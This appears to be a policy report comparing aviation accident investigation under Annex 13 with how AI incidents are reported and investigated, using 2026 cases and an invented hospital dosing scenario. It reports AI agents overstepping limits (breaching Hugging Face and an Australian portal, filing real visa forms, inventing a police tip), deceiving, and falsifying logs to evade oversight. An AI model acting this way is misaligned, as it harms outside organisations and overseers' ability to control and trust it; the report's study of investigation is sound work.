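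Critics also doubted the board's independence. Its government members came from agencies whose own failures might need examining, and its private members often worked for competitors or suppliers of the companies under review. Google's Heather Adkins, the deputy chair, recused herself from the Microsoft review, which removed one conflict of interest but also left the review with one fewer expert. In July 2024 the news outlet ProPublica reported that the board had never investigated the SolarWinds attack, a Russian intrusion into federal agencies, although Biden's order had made it the board's first assignment. Officials replied that others had already studied the attack closely. A review might have embarrassed Microsoft and the government.

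In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, and never finished. A November 2026 bill would create a new board for both cyber and AI incidents.

### Which features carried over

| Feature | Annex 13 | NTSB on automated cars | Cyber Safety Review Board |
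|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systemic causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendations | States must reply within 90 days | The US transport secretary must reply within 90 days | No duty to reply |
| Compulsory access to evidence | Yes | Yes, including by subpoena | No |
| Permanent investigators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to investigate | Every accident | Selected crashes | Selected incidents |
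| Rights for foreign states | Yes | No | No |

The features in the first two rows need little more than cooperative witnesses and capable authors, so a government can copy them by executive order. Compulsory access and a permanent staff need legislation and money. Congress created the NTSB by statute, so the executive branch cannot close it on its own. The statute protects the agency only partly. In May 2025 President Donald Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

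Neither American body gave foreign governments a right to take part in its investigations, although both kinds of incident can involve other countries. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. If one of them had answered the question about the school bus, the NTSB would have had no equivalent of Annex 13 under which to ask the Philippines for help. Microsoft said in 2023 that the hackers who stole its key mainly targeted government agencies in Western Europe, but those governments had no right to see the board's evidence or comment on its draft.

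The board had the opposite problem in its first review, which examined a flaw in the widely used software Log4j. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had discovered the flaw, and China had reportedly punished Alibaba for not telling the government first. The board questioned the Chinese government but received only partial answers, and could not establish whether the reports were true.

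## How AI failures are reported and investigated now

Under Annex 13, the country that reports an accident normally has to investigate it too. For AI, reporting and investigating are largely separate. A few laws require companies to report certain failures to a government. Researchers and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keep public catalogues of failures, which draw heavily on news reports. Finding out why a failure happened is usually left to the company whose model failed.

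### What the laws count as an incident

The OECD's widely used 2024 definition of an AI incident covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or labour law, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Events that nearly caused harm do not count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most official definitions also exclude them.

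The term "serious incident" has almost opposite meanings in Annex 13 and the EU AI Act. In Annex 13 it means a near-accident, while in the Act it means an event that leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI failure that almost kills a patient but causes none of these harms is therefore not a serious incident under the Act.

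California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it limits to four situations:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
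- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

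| Law | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little effect until those rules apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

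Article 73 also requires the company that reports an incident to investigate it. The company must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Annex 13 has a similar duty to protect the wreckage, but under Article 73 the company keeps custody of the evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not give it investigators to send to a developer.

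### The public catalogues

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and includes near-harm as well as harm. The AIAAIC Repository does the same but requires the event to have become public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable news media and uses the OECD's narrower definition of an incident. The three catalogues therefore contain different events, and a rise in one may reflect more press coverage rather than more failures.

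Catalogues help identify recurring failures but rarely explain them. A news story seldom includes the system's logs or the developer's instructions. The catalogues also have no agreed way to count incidents. If one flaw in a model harms a thousand users, it could count as one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem and note that nobody has applied a single classification scheme to the whole AI Incident Database.

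Many failures would also go unnoticed if companies relied only on software to find them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, whereas aviation has collected them since the 1970s.

### The breaches that prompted calls for an investigator

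On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. It did not name a culprit. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that five days later, OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement with Hugging Face that the attack had come from one of OpenAI's models during a test.

OpenAI investigated its own failure and published a technical report on 26 August. According to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the company also quarantined the internal research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI took these substantial steps without an order from a regulator, but it also decided what to examine and what to publish.

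Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The congressional letter asked Anthropic whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. On 10 August, the members of Congress had already asked Anthropic about unusual activity, but its reply did not address the question. The letter also asked whether anybody had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The signatories could only ask for this information, whereas an investigator-in-charge under Annex 13 could have taken control of the logs.

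Anthropic committed to working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, on an independent review of these incidents. On 28 July, METR published a post setting out the questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. A company can get outside help with an investigation, but it chooses who helps and agrees the terms with them.

By early September, experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI failures, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). They argued that the harms so far had been limited but "luck is no substitute for the law".

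Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had also breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the breach happened in June and that OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. Australia could hardly preserve evidence of a breach it did not know about. In this case the manufacturer, OpenAI, knew first, whereas after an air accident abroad the country where it happened usually knows first and has to tell the manufacturer's government.

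### Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In others, it had used flaws in outside software or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic said the effects had been minimal. It left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

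In one case, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

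The other well-known case involved an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a police website for tips about murders, posed as a possible witness and submitted a made-up sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the submission ended up as spam and never reached an investigation. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

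This gap in the instructions resembles the specification errors behind some of the aviation accidents. A useful investigation would examine why the model lied, why nobody had thought of forms, and whether other tests had the same gap. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Like Airbus after the Qantas dives, it could contain the problem before anyone had fully explained it.

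The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that police criticised the company for the delay of about two months. By Hoefer's account, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Legal deadlines such as California's run from discovery, so they would have limited only the short time between detection and telling the police, and a company that monitors its models badly can still meet them.

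It is also doubtful that any of the three laws would have required a report. Based on the published facts, neither the visa applications nor the police tip injured anyone, involved the theft of a model or materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The breaches of Hugging Face and Services Australia were more serious, but they do not clearly meet California's definition either. Much of what the public knows about these events therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them or victims who noticed them.

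### The federal guidance on control incidents

Soon after the October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for advanced AI). Days later, according to Hoefer, the force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process.

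The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance defines a super intelligence control incident, or an AI control incident in ordinary terms, as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The limits can be implicit, and an incident need not affect any outsider.

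The agencies exclude actions that an adversary caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may have caused a control incident without attacking any computer.

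The visa applications fit this definition well, because Anthropic had meant the model to stay on a practice form. The false police tip probably fits too, because few operators would consider inventing a murder witness part of the task, even though no explicit instruction ruled it out.

The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This threshold is probably lower than Annex 13's threshold for a serious incident, which requires a high probability of an accident. A lower threshold brings in more warnings but also more trivial reports. The agencies have left a severity scale to future work.

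All ten practices are voluntary. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and are aimed mainly at organisations that train or test very capable agents with little human supervision. Such an organisation should keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what its agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen its controls before it resumes work. It should then notify the government and share information with the public. Airlines and manufacturers also study their own incidents, and they often know their systems best, but after an aviation accident an investigator independent of them also examines what happened.

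Responsibility is also less clear for AI than for an aircraft. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, along with evidence collection and information sharing.

Hoefer supports the new reporting channels but points out that a candid report could give a plaintiff or a prosecutor evidence of exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Annex 13 deals with a similar problem by restricting the release of witness statements and other records. A voluntary practice cannot create a legal privilege, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep its report short.

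### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

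Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's six-member team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, on more limited terms.

METR's first assessment after this announcement shows how much evidence a developer can remove even with a narrow right to redact. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important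 evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. Annex 13 also keeps some evidence from the public, including cockpit recordings. But the investigation authority decides what to put in its report, and a manufacturer can only comment on the draft.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise in September, but the company's first agreements were narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access.

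The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception:

- **Access:** Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- **Staff and money:** OpenAI approves the people who take part. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
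- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Disputes:** Transluce can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

The restriction on internal models is significant because the model behind the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model. Under these terms, Transluce could study a similar model but could not tell the public what it found. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes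 the pilot because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

There is a good argument for having evaluators on site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test models mostly just before release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Apollo benefits from such arrangements, but its point about timing is sound. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems could also start investigating an incident much faster than one who doesn't.

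The harshest objection concerns independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing. The revocable authority is harder to fix because, unlike a bank's government examiners, METR works under an agreement that the company can end or decline to renew.

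Unlike crash investigators, these evaluators mostly assess how a company tests and controls its models, much as an auditor would. Their agreements do not require anyone to explain a particular failure.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is looking at some of the same events. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

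The FTC can compel companies to produce evidence, which METR and Transluce cannot. But it enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it has to determine whether a company broke the law. It might compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers knew. That does not require the FTC to explain why an agent submitted a form on the wrong website, or to tell other developers what it learned.

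The overlap could also make companies less open. A developer that writes a frank account of an incident for the government's new reporting channel now has to assume that the FTC may ask for it. Annex 13 investigators have their own powers to obtain evidence and rules that restrict what they may pass on, but no American body yet has both for AI control incidents.

### Two bills for an investigation board

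Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create such a body, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to Johnson's report, the president would appoint five members, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party. The board's staff would include engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its findings would not assign legal fault or liability.

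This is close to the NTSB's model, and it would correct the main weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had part-time members and no subpoena power. The bill also covers near misses, in which an unauthorised attack by an agent is narrowly averted. Its scope is narrower in other respects, since the board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The visa applications may fall outside that scope because, although they reached a federal website, they were not a hack in the usual sense. The Hugging Face breach may also fall outside it because Hugging Face is a private company, but the board might reach that breach through its separate task of studying weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

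A second proposal followed in November, after a series of technology outages. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that lawmakers from both parties wanted a board to review cyber and AI incidents, safeguards for AI agents that the federal government uses, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. Support from both parties gives this bill a better chance of passing than Markey's. However, a board without subpoena power and permanent staff would again depend on the companies it was reviewing.

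Neither bill is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

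## Annex 13's roles and evidence rules applied to an AI failure

Both American bills would create a national board, but a single AI failure can hurt people in several countries on the same day. No international rules like Annex 13's exist for AI, so the best available way to test how well Annex 13 would fit is to apply it to an invented case.

### An invented case: wrong doses in two countries

A developer in state A trains an AI model. A firm in state B turns it into an agent that orders medicines for hospital patients. The firm retrains the model on medical records, writes the agent's standing instructions and connects it to a dosing table. The agent runs on servers in state C, and hospitals in states D and E use it.

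One Tuesday, the agent writes 10,000 orders in D and E. Ten of them, all for the same blood thinner, give several times the correct dose. Pharmacists stop five. The other five reach patients, three in D and two in E. One patient in D dies, one in E suffers internal bleeding, and the other three are unharmed. On Monday night, the firm had moved the agent to a new version of the developer's model and changed the dosing table. The cause could be either change or neither.

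### Which state would fill which role

| Role under Annex 13 | Closest match | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence | D and E | Two states share one failure |
| State of Registry | None | AI agents have no nationality |
| State of the Operator | D and E, where the hospitals are | The firm in B may run the agent from day to day |
| State of Design | A | The firm in B altered the design |
| State of Manufacture | B, where the firm put the agent together | Making another copy takes no factory |

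Annex 13 would treat the harms in D and E as separate occurrences, each with its own lead investigator. Under clause 5.1 either state could choose to delegate its investigation to the other, but no rule settles which should lead if both want to. Indonesia and Ethiopia also investigated the two 737 MAX crashes separately, but those crashes were months apart. Investigators in D and E would need the same logs and engineers in the same week.

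Some AI failures have no clear location, such as when an agent posts patients' records online. In aviation the State of Registry would then investigate, but AI has no such state. An aircraft's registration identifies one particular machine and makes one government responsible for its airworthiness. The nearest equivalent to registration for AI is probably the EU's database of AI products. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's incident form asks for a product's number in that database and its software version. These details identify a product rather than a running copy, and they don't help countries outside the EU.

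The hospitals resemble airlines because they chose the agent and their staff give the doses. But an airline trains its own pilots and keeps its own maintenance records, while these hospitals may see only the finished orders. If the firm in B writes the instructions, installs the updates and watches for errors, it does much of an airline's work. Whether the hospitals or the firm count as the operator matters because clause 5.19 guarantees the operator an adviser when its state takes part.

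The design role is also hard to assign. If the firm in B is responsible for the design as a whole, the developer's model is like an engine in another company's aircraft. State A could then only ask to take part, even though the people who know the model best are there. If A is the State of Design instead, its developer may have to answer for a retrained version it has never seen. A rule for AI could give both states the role, which seems the simplest solution.

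State C fits better than the table suggests. If an aircraft used a state's facilities or services, such as air traffic control, before an accident, clause 5.15 requires that state to provide any pertinent information. A country that hosts the servers is in much the same position.

Who holds the evidence is a bigger problem than who holds which title. An aircraft's wreckage and recorders are usually in the country where it crashed, and clause 3.3 requires that country to protect them. But D and E hold only the patients' charts, the infusion pumps and the finished orders. The instructions and the dosing table are in B, and the retrained model and its logs are in C. Clause 3.4 lets the states that registered, operated, designed or built an aircraft ask the State of Occurrence to leave the evidence undisturbed until they can inspect it. For AI, D and E would need to make that request to A, B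 and C. Clause 5.14 requires any state to provide relevant information on request, but a state can't provide a log that a company has overwritten.

Openly released weights, which anyone can download, would leave another gap. If the hospitals used a version that an anonymous volunteer had retrained, State A would still have jurisdiction over the original developer, but that developer would not have made the last change and could not recall the copies. Nobody would be responsible for the final design, so no state could fill the design role. Aviation has a few "orphan" types whose designers have gone out of business, but those aircraft are still on a register, so a regulator can find and ground them. Open release would help investigators in one way, because they could preserve and run the hospital's own copy of the model without permission.

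### Accident, serious incident or near miss

If the tests in Annex 13 applied to patients, they would sort the ten orders roughly like this.

| What happened | Orders | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The patient died or bled internally | 2 | Accident |
| The dose reached a patient, who came to no harm | 3 | Serious incident |
| A pharmacist stopped the order | 5 | Serious incident or ordinary incident, depending on the other checks |

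Under ICAO's guidance, the class of a stopped order would depend on the defences that remained. If a nurse would have checked the dose again at the bedside, it might be an ordinary incident. If the pharmacist's check was the only one left between the patient and a possibly fatal dose, the event was a serious incident in Annex 13's sense. The same error could therefore be classed differently in D and E. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, only the death and the bleeding could be serious incidents.

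Other parts of the definition are harder to adapt. Annex 13 counts an injury as serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, but these patients were already in hospital. It excludes deaths from natural causes, which are much harder to rule out when the victim was already ill. The test for damage to the aircraft has no obvious equivalent, because writing a fatal order does not damage the model.

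Under Annex 13, an event must also happen during a period of operation to count as an accident. For an aircraft with nobody on board, the period starts when the aircraft is ready to move for a flight and ends when it has come to rest and its main engine has shut down. An agent on a server may run for months without stopping. A workable substitute would be the life of one order, from when the agent opens the patient's record until a nurse gives the dose or somebody cancels the order.

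A scheme for AI needs a test for broken limits as well as one for injuries, because a test based only on harm would miss some failures that matter. None of the ten orders is an AI control incident, since writing doses was the agent's task. But if the agent had marked its own orders as approved to bypass the pharmacists, it would have broken a limit its operator had set, even if every dose was correct.

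An authority that investigates AI failures also needs a way to choose cases. Clause 5.1 requires an investigation of every accident, which is possible because air accidents are rare. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that England's National Health Service receives reports of more than 2 million safety incidents a year, about 50,000 of which cause moderate to severe harm or death. If AI agents took part in even a small share of hospital work, a national authority could not investigate every injury. It would have to leave most to the hospitals and select those with wider lessons, such as injuries involving an error by a model that many other hospitals use.

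### One event or ten?

The Tuesday errors could count as ten events (one per order), two (one per country) or one (a single cause). Counting by cause is attractive because one correction might prevent them all, but nobody knows the cause on the first day. The errors in D might come from the new dosing table, and those in E from a records system that sends weights in pounds instead of kilograms.

Accidents with similar harm can have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of two accidents involving the same automated vehicle and similar injuries, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification would treat them as the same kind of event.

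Investigators could sensibly record every affected patient separately but open one investigation into all errors from the same version of the agent. They could divide it later if they found separate causes. They would also need to define when the event ended. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form asks for an end date without explaining whether that means the date of the repair or the date the harm stopped. For example, the firm in B might restore the old version on Tuesday evening, but a patient might keep bleeding until Thursday.

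Whichever count investigators use, they should also record how many orders the agent wrote. Ten errors in 10,000 orders is a very different problem from ten in 10 million. The error rate also determines how hard the failure will be to reproduce.

### Logs, documents and tools

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence about an agent into three categories.

| Category | What it includes | In the invented case |
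|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including instructions, written reasoning and actions | The weight the agent received, its reasoning about the dose, and the order it sent |
| System documentation and access | Versions, training methods, records of changes, settings, and the means to run the model again | What the developer changed in the new version, and how the firm in B retrained the model |
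| Tool information | Which tools the agent could use, what it asked of them and what they returned | The dosing table before and after Monday night, and the value it gave for each patient |

Investigators use this evidence to test possible causes. If the retraining gave the model a harmful tendency, Ezell and colleagues would call that a system factor. They would call a wrong number in the dosing table a contextual factor, like the false sensor data that activated MCAS. If the agent was given the right kidney test but didn't use it, they would call that a cognitive error. The term describes a visible mistake in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. One wrong order could involve all three factors. The retraining might have made the model more likely to rely on the table even when the result was absurd.

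The paper recommends that a company's incident report identify the exact version of the model and the rest of the system, give the settings that are not sensitive, and include logs with private details removed. It also recommends that the company keep the complete logs and its records of changes, in case investigators need more than the report contains.

A company with complete logs can still search the wrong ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how this happened after Claude broke into outside systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs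 of internet access, and found no other case as serious. METR (2026) also noted gaps in the transcripts it had received for the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI then supplied a fuller set. Both gaps came to light because an outsider needed the data, which is a good argument for letting someone other than the developer examine it.

If the hospitals ran the agent on their own computers, some of the evidence would be there. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report what they describe as the first empirical forensic study of a personal AI assistant, OpenClaw. They examined its code, compared the traces it left at different stages of its work, and sorted them into five groups, which they checked against published lists of traces from two related systems. An investigator in D could use a list of these traces to decide what to copy before anybody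 restarted the machine.

### An ethical black box

Winfield and colleagues propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would store what the sensors detected, what the motors did and the main decisions the robot's software made, with the time of each. Like a flight recorder, it would keep only the most recent data, overwriting anything older. They say an aircraft's data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds.

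They test the idea on a case they invented. An elderly woman falls at home, and her care robot, which should call for help, does nothing. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's wireless hub and that its sensors were producing bad data. The robot had repeatedly said aloud that it needed help with the connection, but the woman probably hadn't understood. The recorder data doesn't show why the sensors were failing, but investigators find the likely reason when they interview the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week.

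The investigators connect the facts using why-because analysis. They start with the harm and ask whether it would still have happened without each earlier event. They also include things that should have happened but did not, such as the call for help. They end up treating the woman's fall and the missing alarm as separate accidents with separate causes, and the robot contributed only to the second. In the hospital case, the same method would distinguish why the agent gave wrong orders from why later checks didn't stop five of them.

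A software agent can't carry a recorder as an aircraft does, so the hospital, the firm in B and the server company would each have to record what the agent sent and received, and investigators would have to match the records. At least one of those records should be out of the agent's reach, because an agent, unlike an autopilot, may try to edit them. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face incident. The blogger Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR found entries the agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

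### What has to be frozen

The standard procedures for digital evidence do not fully cover AI. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says they already deal with data that vanishes quickly and with custody, but do not describe in detail how to handle model weights, prompts or records of an agent's tool use. On Tuesday evening, the companies in the invented case would need to preserve at least these:

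- **The model version.** This means the retrained weights that wrote the orders, as well as the previous version for comparison. A product name is not enough, because a provider may update a model without changing its name or send requests to different models without telling the user.
- **The instructions.** These include the standing instructions from the firm in B, the hospital's request, and any text that software added automatically.
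- **The tool records.** The dosing table may change again by Wednesday, so investigators need a copy of the table itself and of every answer it gave.
- **The settings.** One is the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Another is the random seed, the number from which the computer generates that element of chance.

The firm could do all this without keeping the agent out of service, since it can copy a model exactly and deploy a corrected version. An airline, by contrast, usually can't use an aircraft while investigators hold it. Investigators should also record a digital fingerprint of each file when they copy it, so they can later show that nobody has altered it.

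The Hugging Face case shows that investigators cannot test their theories on a model unless someone preserves it in a usable form. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. But they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either, according to Henry. They were in the position of crash investigators who have the cockpit voice recording but no aircraft of that type on which to test a theory.

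METR has asked for much more in future investigations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. It also wants developers to test how the behaviour changes when they remove part of the training data. That could be very expensive for a large model, since they may have to repeat much of the training.

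### Rerunning a rare failure

Suppose investigators have the frozen agent and want to see it write a wrong dose. If the chance of an error in one run is p, the chance of no error is 1 − p. In n independent runs, the chance of no error at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, they need to reduce that figure to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the rate on that Tuesday, n is 2.996 / 0.0010005, or about 3,000 runs.

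| Chance of failure per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of runs is manageable. If each takes two minutes, 3,000 would take 100 hours one after another, but about an hour on a hundred copies of the agent. Crash investigators can repeat a flight that many times only in a simulator. The hospital agent likewise has to run against copies of the dosing table and the patient records, so that it doesn't send new orders to real patients, and somebody has to build those copies.

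Finding the cause takes more runs than observing the failure. To separate the effects of Monday night's two changes, investigators would test the old and new models with both the old and new tables, four combinations that need about 12,000 runs in total. Even 12,000 may be too few, because at one error in a thousand they would expect only about three errors in each batch of 3,000, and a difference between three errors and none could easily be chance. Similarly, if 3,000 runs of the corrected agent produce no errors, its error rate is probably below one in a thousand but may not be zero.

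Good logs can reduce the number of runs needed to reproduce an error. Suppose they show that all ten patients were missing a kidney test, and that only one order in a hundred is missing it. The error rate among those orders is then one in ten, and 29 runs are probably enough to produce an error. With the original seed and settings, investigators might reproduce one on the first attempt, unless the servers process the request differently the second time.

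Some real failures are common enough to study without thousands of runs. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in a simulated network with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 more runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. AISI reported the incident in August, and Anthropic published its assessment in October alongside an independent report. AISI had run the tests itself, so it did not depend on Anthropic for its first evidence. A hospital investigating a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, with no copy of the model, would be in a much weaker position.

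The formula is valid only if the reruns resemble the original. A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, and then even 30,000 clean runs would prove little.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research studies the numerical activity inside a model to work out how it produces its output. This is attractive to an investigator because someone can rerun the model on the same inputs and examine that activity, whereas the BEA could not determine what the pilots of Air France flight 447 believed.

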